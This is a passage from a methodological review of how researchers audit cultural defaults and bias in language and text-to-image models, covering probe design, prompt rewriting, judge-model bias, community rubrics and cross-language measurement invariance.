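Many people outside Britain eat toast, so a model that picks the most widely shared breakfast will look British or American. The labels can also hide a British answer. If a model picks porridge because it's a common breakfast in Scotland, the answer is counted as West Javan.

The researchers then added context in steps. When the prompt gave the user's location, models picked that place's option 43 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. When the prompt also said that the user wanted a "locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice", they picked it 50 to 66 per cent of the time. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) used subtler cues, such as a mention of the shopping site Flipkart (India) or Coupang (South Korea). As the cues accumulated, models' answers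 to questions such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening differed more between countries.

Arora and colleagues conclude that steering made the inequality worse. They report that it widened the gap in every model between four favoured places (the United Kingdom, the United States, China and South Korea) and three neglected ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). But the gaps with and without steering seem to be on different scales. The figures without steering are shares of a total divided among 12 cultures, whereas those with steering are consistent with the published rates at which models picked the culture in the prompt, which average about 60 per cent.

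Each question offers only four of the 12 cultures, so a default share of 3.0 per cent means that models picked the Northern Nigerian option about 9 per cent of the times it was offered. When given the user's location and the instruction, they picked it 41 per cent of the time. Measured this way, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 30 points to about 17. Models still do badly on Northern Nigeria, but telling them where the user lives helps a good deal.

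In the last condition, the prompt gave no location but included one fact about each option, such as that toast is a staple breakfast in the United Kingdom. The choices barely changed. The team sees this as evidence of a deeply entrenched preference, but the facts gave the model no reason to switch, since they didn't indicate where the user was.

### Counting the dishes in five dinners

A multiple-choice question about breakfast limits a model to four answers. Zhao and colleagues instead let the model write freely and score the things it mentions. GPT-4o-mini picks out the dishes, and their software looks up each one in Wikidata, first in the prompt's language and then in English. Because a name like "lemon" could refer to a fruit or a film, the software follows Wikidata's categories upwards until it reaches one that fits the topic, such as food, and discards the item if it finds none.

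Suppose a model writes five short texts about a person having dinner:

- Emma eats roast chicken after her father says grace.
- Tyler eats spaghetti in front of a baseball game.
- Ashley heats up some soup after her shift at the diner.
- Jake cooks spaghetti for his roommates.
- Megan picks up sushi on the drive home.

The texts contain four different dishes, so diversity is 4. Specificity is the share of items that come from a given country. If Wikidata lists Italy for spaghetti, Japan for sushi and nothing for the other two, Italy and Japan each score 25 per cent and the United States scores zero. Yet a reader would place all five dinners in America because of the names, the baseball, the diner and the drive home, which don't affect the score because the software counts only food.

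Jake's spaghetti doesn't count either. The formula takes the union of all the items, so each dish counts once. Counting every mention would give Italy 40 per cent. Mentions seem the better choice for measuring a default, because otherwise a dish in 499 texts counts no more than a dish in one. One model did repeat an answer that often, naming *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts when the English prompt asked for an American reading a favourite book.

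The researchers measure consistency across languages by dividing the number of items that two languages share by the number that appear in either. If the Italian version of the prompt produces spaghetti, soup and risotto, it shares two dishes with the English version out of five in total, which gives 0.4. The three larger models averaged about 0.2 and Mistral 7B 0.11. A low score can be acceptable when the prompt names no country, since an Italian speaker may be happy to get risotto. If the prompt names Japan, though, the dishes arguably shouldn't depend much on the language of the request.

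When the prompt named no country, 8.9 per cent of the items in Llama 3.1 8B's Japanese texts came from Japan, and 5.6 per cent of those in its Turkish texts came from Turkey. In its English texts, 3.8 per cent came from Italy and only 0.4 per cent from the United States. However, about 95 per cent of the English items counted towards none of the 19 countries in the study, so these figures are weak evidence that the model defaults to Italian culture in English.

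Zhao and colleagues say that gaps in Wikidata are rare and have little effect on the results. They also say that the method covers concrete things like food and music, not values.

### Names and wording as false evidence

Names don't count in the dinner example, but other audits can give them too much weight. For *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models, all about people in 18 occupations. Much of the paper is about gender stereotypes. For the part on culture, AI models searched the stories and news reports for cultural markers such as "Monsieur Léon", "Grandma Li", croissants and the abacus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated how relevant each marker was to an English-, French- or Chinese-speaking context, from 1 to 7.

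Markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context of their own language than for the other two. This is limited evidence that the models adapt their stories to the culture, because naming an accountant Léon does little to make a story about him French.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which language a marker came from, then removed the easy clues one at a time. With the original wording, it was right 99.1 per cent of the time, as expected when a third of the possible answers are in Chinese characters. Accuracy fell to 72.1 per cent after the markers were translated into English, and to 55.8 per cent when names were also replaced with the word "entity". Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, so wording and names supplied most of the signal, but not all.

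The remainder may understate the cultural content, because the masking also removed works of art, nationalities and events such as festivals, which are part of culture as well as names. The team translated single markers rather than whole stories, so the test can't detect differences in plot, such as whether a nurse defers to a surgeon.

Only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news reports contained any marker that the team counted. The rest may still have a default culture, but this method cannot detect it. People also disagreed about relevance, with an agreement score of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and Claude was lower, at 0.28.

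The same controls would be useful in other audits. An auditor who finds that Turkish prompts produce Turkish dinners could translate the texts into English, replace the names, and ask people from Turkey whether they still recognise the dinner as Turkish.

### What would count as unbiased

An auditor needs some idea of what the distribution should be before calling a default biased. Arora and colleagues define an unbiased model as one that picks each of their 12 cultures equally often. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues use normalised entropy, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a model mentions all the countries it names equally often. Instruction training raised the average number of countries named from 116 to 149 but lowered the entropy from 0.73 to 0.65, so whether it made the models more diverse depends on the measure used.

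Whether an even split is neutral depends on how the auditor drew up the list of cultures. The 12 cultures in DiSCo include Indonesia and also West Java, which is part of Indonesia, but cover only the north of Nigeria. If a list divided the United States into regions, Americans would get several shares.

An auditor could instead weight cultures by population, which can reverse the verdict. China got 9.8 per cent of the choices in DiSCo, slightly more than an even share. By population it should get over half, so the same figure would show severe neglect. An auditor could also weight cultures by who is likely to be asking. The prompts were in English, and Americans and Britons probably make up well over 35 per cent of the people in those 12 places who write to chatbots in English. By that standard, the models choose them too rarely.

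Matching the distribution of text on the web would be a poor standard, because a model could meet it while reproducing the imbalance that many audits are designed to find. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that Hindi has 609 million speakers but makes up 0.19 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while German has 134 million speakers and makes up 6.0 per cent.

Which of these references is right depends on what the auditor thinks a model should do for its users, so the models' answers can't settle it. The auditor can at least choose a reference before seeing the results, publish the raw counts, and show whether the conclusion holds with a different one.

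An even spread across cultures may also be the wrong goal. A model that spread its dinner stories evenly over 12 cultures would give a Hindi speaker in Delhi an Indian dinner about one time in 12, or never if India wasn't on the list. She might prefer a model that strongly favours India in Hindi, as the Japan study found, or one that asks her where the dinner takes place. DiSCo can't give credit for asking, because it requires a single-letter answer.

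## Image probes and their scoring

A text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written prompt, must fill in many details the prompt leaves open. A picture of a dinner has to show a table or a mat, clothes, faces and food, whereas a written story can omit details such as the furniture. Pictures therefore hold a lot of evidence about a model's default culture, but they are harder to score than text. Software can look up the dishes named in a text, but a person or another model must first recognise the dishes in a picture.

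Most image audits work in roughly the same way. The auditor lists things associated with each country, puts each one into a fixed template such as "a photo of a guide cane", generates one or more pictures per prompt, and scores them.

### From a database to a thousand prompts

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of cultural items from Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States for CUBE, a test set described in *Beyond Aesthetics*. The list covers cuisine, landmarks and art, which includes clothing. Their software started from general Wikidata entries, such as "dish", and followed links to more specific ones. It saved an entry if it had a country or a country of origin, and otherwise checked the entries below it. For example, bread has no country of origin, but Wikidata lists filone, a kind of bread, as Italian. This produced about 500,000 entries.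 GPT-4 Turbo then removed those that didn't belong and GPT-4 added popular items that were missing, which left about 300,000.

The team chose 1,000 of these for its prompts, using the number of Google results for a user in each country as a rough measure of popularity, and checked the selection by hand. Choosing famous items makes the test lenient. A model that can't draw a country's best-known dishes will probably fail on obscure ones too, but a good picture of sushi is little evidence that the model can draw everyday meals in Osaka.

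Kannen and colleagues distinguish cultural awareness from cultural diversity. A model shows awareness if it draws a named item accurately, and diversity if it avoids a narrow stereotype when the prompt leaves the choice open, as in "Image of Nigerian dish". A model that always answered this prompt with an accurate picture of jollof rice would show awareness but no diversity. To measure diversity, they adapted the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, and weighted it by the items' quality. If the auditor compares dishes rather than pixels, four pictures of jollof rice count as about one item, while four unrelated dishes count as about four. Measuring diversity therefore requires more than one picture per prompt.

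To score awareness, people from each country judged whether the items in pictures from Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL belonged to their country. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched its description and how realistic it looked. One picture of sushi got 5 for the match but 1 for realism, because the fish looked "made of glossy plastic". A picture meant to show a lavallière, a French necktie, looked real but showed something else. Both models scored lower for Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, especially on the match.

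### Pictures that get worse with editing

*Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested five families of open image models on China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Its 36 subjects come from eight categories, including food, wildlife and people. The prompts have the form "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic". Other versions use "modern" instead of "traditional", or leave out the era or the country.

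The researchers grouped similar pictures and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the groups. On a scale where 1 means identical, pictures from prompts that named no country scored 0.892 against American ones. The published examples of a chef, a farmer and a bride and groom look almost the same with and without "United States" in the prompt. But China and South Korea scored 0.888 against each other without either being the other's default, so the measure shows that the no-country pictures resemble American ones but not that they depict America. In all five models, both sets also leaned towards modern rather than traditional scenes.

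The second half of the study concerns editing, which people often use to correct a picture that looks wrong. The researchers told each editing model to change a picture to represent, for example, traditional food in Nigeria, and repeated the instruction for five rounds. Seventeen people, each judging only their own country, rated the original and the results of rounds one, three and five. Their ratings fell by more than 40 per cent on average. CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text, stayed flat or rose slightly, so an auditor who relied on it would have passed pictures that the raters strongly disliked.

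*Exposing Blindspots* attributes the decline to a loss of cultural detail, but the human score averages ratings of cultural representation and image quality, and repeated editing can degrade any picture. The scores also fell steeply for American subjects, which is hard to explain if the models lose the details of cultures they draw badly. An automatic aesthetic score that ignores culture fell too, and it correlated more closely with the human score (0.78) than CLIPScore did (0.42). Much of the decline may therefore be a general loss of image quality, which at least one standard measure detected.

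The researchers also built their own automatic measure. A language model writes yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia passages about the subject, and a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, answers them. They report that this measure agreed with people on which picture was best 73.8 per cent of the time. However, only one of the 30 agreement rates they list by model and country is that high, so the overall figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

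Two smaller tests give more specific evidence of cultural failures. When asked for text in a local script, the models often drew gibberish. When asked to restyle a whole scene for another country, two editing models tended to change the colours or add a symbol and leave clothes, signs and buildings as they were. They also often turned scenes into paintings when the target was outside the United States, while American versions stayed photographic.

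### A hidden rewriting step

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the auditor's prompt, usually making it much longer, before passing it to the image model. This violates an assumption of all these tests, that the image model receives the prompt as the auditor wrote it. Users typically can't switch off the rewriting, and the web versions of these products don't show them the new prompt. When researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", the rewritten prompt added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree.

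In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited this step with a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW. They began with 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", spread evenly over 14 areas of life, including housing, religion, work and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped to write them. Each subject appears once in English with no country, and 31 more times with a country named and in a language used there, so "a living room in Italy" is written in Italian. The set covers 15 languages, and some countries appear in more than one, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. It contains 8,960 prompts in total (280 × 32).

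The team sent them all to three systems: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, with GPT-5.4-nano as the rewriter. It had also planned to test xAI's system, but around March 2026 xAI stopped returning the rewritten prompts, which outsiders need to audit the rewriting step.

Some prompts produced no image. DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of the political prompts about mainland China and 50 per cent of the Russian-language political prompts about Russia, but less than 17 per cent of those about the English-speaking countries. The missing images, like refusals to answer value questions, are concentrated in particular places and topics.

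The first measure, the contextual markedness score (CMS), shows how much the rewritten prompt changes when the original names a country. Software converts both rewritten prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then compares them:

CMS = 1 − cosine similarity (version with no country, version with a country)

A score of 0 means that the software detects no difference in meaning between the two versions. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, prompted in Finnish, reached 0.47 with DALL-E 3. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland ought to differ from one in Texas. Language may explain part of the gap, because the prompts that named no country were in English, as were the American and British ones, but most of the others weren't.

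The cultural flattening score (CFS) is meant to detect a small set of words that the rewriter adds whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues took the words each rewriter added, removed place names, and scored each word by how often it appeared for one country and how rarely for the others. They counted words with scores in the top quarter for each system as distinctive. Prevalence is the share of a country's added vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words.

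CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose 18 per cent of the words added for Switzerland are distinctive (the prevalence) and 90 per cent of the Swiss prompts received one of the top ten (the spread). The score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54, which would be among the highest in the study. The team wanted a high score only where both parts are high, but a simple average lets a large spread make up for a low prevalence. A geometric mean, the square root of their product, would give 0.40.

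The Swiss and Nordic prompts scored highest. "Alps", "chalet" and "snow" appeared in Swiss prompts on almost any subject, and a request for a Finnish lawyer returned snow-dusted buildings and a flag. These are rich European countries, so the flattening doesn't simply follow a divide between the West and everywhere else. The rewriters also added words such as "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico, but they used some countries' distinctive words more selectively than Switzerland's.

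### Original and rewritten prompts compared

When a rewritten prompt and the resulting picture are both stereotyped, the image model might have drawn the same stereotype from the original prompt. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev, keeping all other settings the same. They used only the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, so that a change of language couldn't affect the comparison. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions.

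For British subjects, the share of FLUX.2 pictures whose description contained "jack", as in Union Jack, rose from 11.7 per cent with the original prompts to 39.8 per cent with the rewritten ones. With SDXL it rose from 1.8 to 17.9 per cent. The share of FLUX.2's Australian pictures whose description contained "desert" rose from 0 to 14.3 per cent. Across the four countries, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common in the descriptions of each model's pictures, and only one or two became rarer. Since the image model was the same in both conditions, the rewritten prompts must have caused the increase.

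India was a partial exception. The image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewritten prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Flattening scores for the pictures also rose for every country in both models. But several scores are above 1, which the published formula doesn't allow, so the word counts are better evidence.

The researchers ran a further test on Switzerland, the only country for which they separated translation from rewriting. Translating the prompt mostly introduced words with no obvious link to Swiss culture, such as "billboard", while rewriting it introduced "fondue" and "lederhosen".

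This shows that one small rewriting model can put stereotypes into the pictures of two open image models. Outsiders can't measure how much of the stereotyping in the commercial products comes from rewriting, because they can't run those image models without it. Across the three products, 33 to 46 per cent of the words that distinguished a country's pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. Some of the rest may come from the image models.

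An audit of a commercial image generator has to test the whole product as people use it, including any rewriter that changes the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The auditor should save the rewritten prompt with every picture. Otherwise, a developer could retrain the image model to fix a problem that the rewriter causes. The auditor should also record which rewriter was in use, because a company can replace it without changing the image model's name. Results for an open model that an auditor runs alone don't apply to a product that adds a rewriter, even if both image models draw equally well from the same text.

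The rewriting step also makes probes harder to standardise, because two products given the prompt "a family having dinner" may generate images from quite different descriptions. Comparing the results is still a fair test of the products, but not of their image models.

### Judge models and the order of the pictures

An audit with thousands of pictures needs a cheap way to score them, and many auditors use a vision-language model as the judge. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested how well such judges choose. Seo, who was also first author on *Exposing Blindspots*, used 300 prompts about ten countries from CulturalFrames, a public collection with human ratings of its pictures. For each prompt, the judge saw three or four pictures and picked the best. Seo then repeated the choice with the same pictures in two other orders.

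Qwen3-VL-4B, a judge model with about 4 billion parameters, picked the first picture 48.8 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent expected by chance. Reordering the pictures changed its choice on 59.7 per cent of prompts. For a Chilean family lunch with pastel de choclo, it chose whichever picture came first, so the average human rating of its choice was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending on the order. Replacing the pictures' letter labels with random codes didn't remove the bias.

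Over all 300 prompts, the pictures it chose had an average human rating of 0.770. Choosing at random would have given 0.730, and always choosing the highest-rated picture would have given 0.929. Choosing the picture with the highest CLIP similarity to the prompt, which doesn't depend on the order of the pictures, gave 0.799.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the same judge picked the first picture 27.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly the chance rate, and its choices averaged about 0.83. Seo had to compress this model to fit it in memory, so Seo retested the smaller one with the same compression, and its bias remained. Size therefore seems to explain the difference. But the larger judge still chose a different picture on 43.0 per cent of prompts when the order changed, so an auditor can't assume that a judge with no position bias is consistent.

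A common safeguard is to keep only the choices that a judge makes regardless of the order in which the options are shown. This worked well for the small judge, whose unanimous choices beat random choice by 0.141, while its choices on the other prompts were slightly worse than random. For the larger judge, the discarded choices were 0.068 better than random, so the safeguard mostly removed good decisions. An auditor who changes judges has to test the safeguard again.

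Seo compared only two sizes of one model family in this way and tested no large commercial judge, so the study doesn't show at what size position bias disappears in general. The human ratings measured how well a picture met the request, which includes much besides culture. Many audits have a judge score one picture at a time, which avoids any effect of picture order, but scoring still requires knowledge of what a good picture would show.

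### Criteria from people who know the object

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked 27 people to supply those criteria: ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects in hour-long online workshops. The facilitator showed generated pictures and real photographs, with descriptions for blind participants, and asked whether each could represent the object to the public. The facilitator pressed participants to explain their answers, and they then listed the features that mattered most.

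The researchers turned these answers into a rubric of five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object, and a picture had to meet all of them to count as appropriate. Many criteria concern how the object is used. For example, people from Tamil Nadu pointed out that a mridangam, a drum, needs the leather straps along its body for tuning. Other criteria reflect how participants want the object to be shown. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but the blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind. An accurate picture of a real device can therefore fail, because the rubric also checks whether the picture shows a culture the way its people want others to see it.

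When the team asked GPT-4o to write rubrics without the workshops, its version for the notetaker called for a display that gives visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the one from the workshops.

To test whether a judge model could apply the workshop rubrics, the team generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image models. Both GPT-4o and a researcher who had led the relevant workshops labelled the pictures, and they agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of them. Because few pictures were appropriate, a judge could reach high agreement with the researcher by rejecting every one. The last column below gives the agreement rate for such a judge.

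| Object | Appropriate, according to the researcher | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than a rule that rejects every picture only for the guide cane. Such a rule would be useless in practice because it would never recognise a good picture, so the comparison shows that overall agreement is a poor test when nearly every picture fails. GPT-4o accepted 17 per cent of the boat pictures, although none met the rubric, and recognised only 22 per cent of the appropriate board game pictures.

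Agreement on individual criteria is more informative. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent on whether the braille was valid and 43 per cent on the shape of the boat's stern. An auditor could use GPT-4o to score the cane's colour and have a braille reader check the braille.

The labels came from researchers, so the study doesn't directly test how often the judge agrees with the communities. When a researcher applied the rubric to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority view more than 80 per cent of the time, but those views had also informed the rubric. Participants disagreed about a third of the pictures. The team dropped criteria that divided participants, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape. This makes the rubric easier to apply but leaves the disagreement out of the score.

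### Keeping the disagreement

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) set out in *Back to the Communities* to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements, but participants persuaded them not to. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries. In three workshops with 34 people, specialists in culture warned against a universal test and said that members of a culture should judge pictures of it.

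The resulting method has six steps. Evaluators write down who they are, agree on prompt templates, and note what they expect a picture to include or avoid. They then generate at least three pictures per prompt, rate each one against those expectations, and discuss the results with others from the same culture. Writing the expectations first makes it harder for evaluators to adjust their standards to fit the model's output.

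The team tried this on 312 pictures from Gemini, using 13 prompts for each of eight countries. Team members rated the pictures of their own countries, along with 16 outside evaluators. They found stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures and judged about half of those demeaning. Pictures of Irish birthday parties showed leprechaun hats and shamrocks. One Irish evaluator thought the model had drawn "an Irish-themed birthday party", which is a reasonable reading of "a birthday party in Ireland" but poorly represents how Irish people celebrate.

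Agreement within the groups was often low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.53 among the Pakistani evaluators, 0.01 among the South Koreans and −0.06 among the Nigerians. With so few people in each group, one dissenter can change these figures a lot, but the discussions explained some of the differences. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator gave low marks to pictures of Bavarian lederhosen that the French speakers had accepted as Swiss. All the Swiss evaluators found every picture stereotyped and none demeaning, because Switzerland uses the same images to attract tourists. The Ugandan group judged 60 per cent of its pictures demeaning, and one member feared that the grass-thatched huts would keep tourists away.

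Kiden and colleagues relied on people for these ratings, so their results can't show whether a judge model would agree. The French-speaking evaluators accepted the lederhosen as Swiss, but their German-speaking colleague rejected them. An auditor using a judge model would therefore have to choose which evaluators it should match.

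## Whether a probe means the same thing across languages, countries and machines

A written probe can fail before anyone scores the answers, because people may interpret the same words as different questions. Cross-cultural psychologists have studied this problem in surveys for decades and distinguish construct, method and item bias.

Construct bias means that the idea being measured differs between groups. Suppose an auditor measures respect for elders using the question about the youngest at the table waiting for the eldest. In a society where people show respect mainly by having their ageing parents live with them, the probe misses most of the idea. BLEnD's question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China is a cruder case, since the holiday isn't Chinese.

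Method bias comes from how questions are asked, so it can affect a whole set of probes at once. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) imagines two countries whose people view something equally favourably and rate it on a four-point scale. Both averages should be about 3.5. But if people in one country tend to choose the ends of the scale and people in the other avoid them, the averages move towards 4 and 3, a gap of up to a third of the scale's range.

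Item bias affects a single probe. For example, many people in northern England would take "How often should a family have tea together?" to be about their evening meal, while most Londoners would take it to be about a drink. The two groups may give different answers even if they value time with their families equally.

These problems are separate from the noise that auditors measure by changing the prompt or the random seed. A thousand answers to the tea question would give a very precise average, but that average would still combine answers to two different questions.

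### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, quote the standard definition of a probe that works the same way in every group, which the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the underlying trait, y is a particular level of it, g is a group, and F is the distribution of answers. Among people with the same level of the trait, knowing someone's group should not help predict their answer. If two people respect their elders equally, but the one from Osaka tends to answer 5 and the one from Lagos 4, the probe is not invariant. Invariance doesn't require Osaka and Lagos to have the same average, because groups can differ in the trait itself.

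Nobody can observe the trait directly. Researchers therefore assume a simple relationship between trait and answer, estimate it separately in each group, and compare the results:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait, and ε is noise. Researchers check how much of this equation is the same across groups.

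| Level of invariance | What has to match | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which probes reflect which trait | The general structure, but not scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences and relationships within each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average scores |

Suppose the English question about waiting for the eldest has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.5. Model A has a trait level of 6 and scores 4, while model B has a trait level of 4 and scores 3. A translator renders "important" with a word closer to "essential", which lowers the intercept to 0.5, so the models now score 3.5 and 2.5. A still leads B by one point, so an auditor can compare the two models within either language. But an auditor who compared A's 4 in English with its 3.5 in translation would mistake the effect of the translator's word choice for a cultural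 difference.

A stable ranking of models doesn't justify comparing their scores across languages. In GYROval, the ranking held up well, but Didenko and colleagues report that changing the test conditions could shift absolute scores by more than a fifth of the scale.

### When a translated question gets harder

For questions with a gold answer, the counterpart of a shifted intercept is a change in difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, use a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

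P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering an English question with a difficulty of 0, so it should get about 73 out of 100 such questions right. If translation makes half of the questions harder by 1.14 and leaves the model's ability unchanged, its chance on those questions falls to 47 per cent and its total to about 60. An auditor would probably report that the model knows less about the culture in the second language.

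If the other 50 questions became easier by the same amount, the total would be about 68. The average would then look fairly stable even though every question had changed.

Psychologists say an item shows differential item functioning when test-takers with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups or, here, read different versions. To detect this, researchers need anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both versions, to put the two versions on one scale. If all 100 questions became harder by the same amount in one language, researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the questions had changed or the model was worse in that language.

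Dhar and colleagues applied the method to two translated tests, neither mainly about culture. They gave 102 models a set of 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a set of 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

A question's difficulty in one language only moderately predicted its difficulty in another. The rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.50 for maths and 0.52 for general knowledge. For maths, it was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. A question's ability to separate strong models from weak ones carried over much less well, with an average correlation of about 0.10. An auditor who picks questions because they separate models well in English therefore can't count on them to do so in Swahili.

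The team then looked for individual questions that had shifted relative to English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. It flagged 48.3 per cent of the maths problems it tested and 31.8 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. The average shift for maths was 1.14, the figure in the example above. Swahili had the highest share of flagged general-knowledge questions, at 69 per cent.

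These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least. If the anchors count as unshifted, the shares fall to about 36 and 24 per cent. The significance tests may also find too many shifts, because many models on public leaderboards descend from a few base models, so their results aren't independent. Even so, many questions aren't equally hard in both languages.

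The general-knowledge results give some reason to expect the difficulty of cultural probes to vary more across languages, since difficulty was less consistent in the humanities, business and social science than in science and medicine. Dhar and colleagues suggest that an auditor retranslate or remove questions whose difficulty shifts between languages. That is good advice for maths, but a question in a cultural test may become easier in Korean because Korean text discusses the custom more. Removing that question would discard part of what the auditor wanted to find.

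### What back-translation can't catch

Researchers usually check a translation with back-translation. One translator puts the probe into the new language, a second who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and the researcher compares the result with the original. This catches obvious mistakes but not changes that the original language can't express.

In Kumar's *Lost in Translation* (2026), many machine-translated Korean items had two answer options at different levels of politeness, a difference that would mostly disappear in back-translation to English. Some translations turned the name "Ebony" into the word for the wood, which a back-translator could well translate as "ebony". In other items the options differed only in "he" and "she", so the Swahili versions were identical because Swahili pronouns don't mark gender. Kumar removed 37 translations whose two options had become the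 same.

An error-free translation can still change what a probe measures. In Germany, "Would you call your boss by their first name?" is a reasonable question about informality. In Iceland, people use first names for almost everyone, so even a perfect translation would reveal very little about how formal someone is, and the loading in the equation would be close to zero.

### Rewording English as a control

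Kumar's main experiment measures how much a score changes when an auditor translates the test items out of English and back again. The items test stereotypes about gender, race, religion and similar categories, so the results don't directly concern cultural knowledge or values, but the method would suit a cultural audit.

Each of the 362 English items has a short context and two continuations, one stereotyped and one counter-stereotyped. The items were translated into seven other languages with Google Translate. Kumar calculated the probability of each continuation under ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, then converted the results into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference.

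The average English score was 0.536. Every model scored lower in every other language, with average drops ranging from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. Many auditors would conclude from these scores alone that the models are less biased outside English.

Kumar measured how much rewording alone changes the score by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and by having a language model reword 100 of them. The typical gap between original and reworded English was 0.008, so rewording alone could account for the Spanish drop. In an item-by-item comparison, scores in Hindi, Swahili and Korean fell clearly further than scores for reworded English, while those in Arabic, Chinese and French fell only marginally further.

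The more important result is that an item's English score correlated more strongly with its score after rewording (0.48) than with its score after translation (0.23). Bad translations don't explain this, because the correlation was still only 0.27 among the 69 per cent of translations that Claude Opus 5.5 judged fully faithful.

The models' scores on individual items were generally about as far from 0.5, the score for no preference, in other languages as in English. But in the other languages, scores were above 0.5 on some items and below it on others, so they partly cancelled out in the average. A lower average in Hindi therefore doesn't show that a model is fairer to anyone in Hindi.

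To check whether the Hindi scores were erratic, Kumar had another model reword the Hindi and Spanish items within each language. The correlations were 0.84 for Hindi and 0.82 for Spanish, which is good evidence that the scores in these languages weren't random. These figures can't fairly be compared with the 0.48 for English, because the Hindi and Spanish rewordings changed less of the text and kept the words that distinguished the two continuations.

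The experiment can't show why the pattern changes. The models may have learned different associations from Hindi text, or the translated sentences may no longer express the same stereotype. All ten models were given the same translations, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Items written by native speakers for each language would help. Kumar wrote 21 items directly in the other languages, but a native speaker had checked only the Hindi ones.

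Such comparisons also need many items. With about 360 per language, the study's test detected a true shift of 0.02 only 19 per cent of the time. Kumar estimates that detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 850. The numbers would differ for another kind of score, but the Cultural Probe Dataset has only 200 probes for two dimensions.

### From people to models

Auditors who give a model a value survey go a step further than translation, because they use questions written for people on a machine. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They argue that a psychological test is calibrated on a particular population, and that its scores mean little outside that population until someone rechecks the calibration.

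A model can easily get a human-looking score on a personality questionnaire. These questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "I keep my cool" in a measure of neuroticism, and the scorer flips those answers. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything therefore scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would seem to have an ordinary personality.

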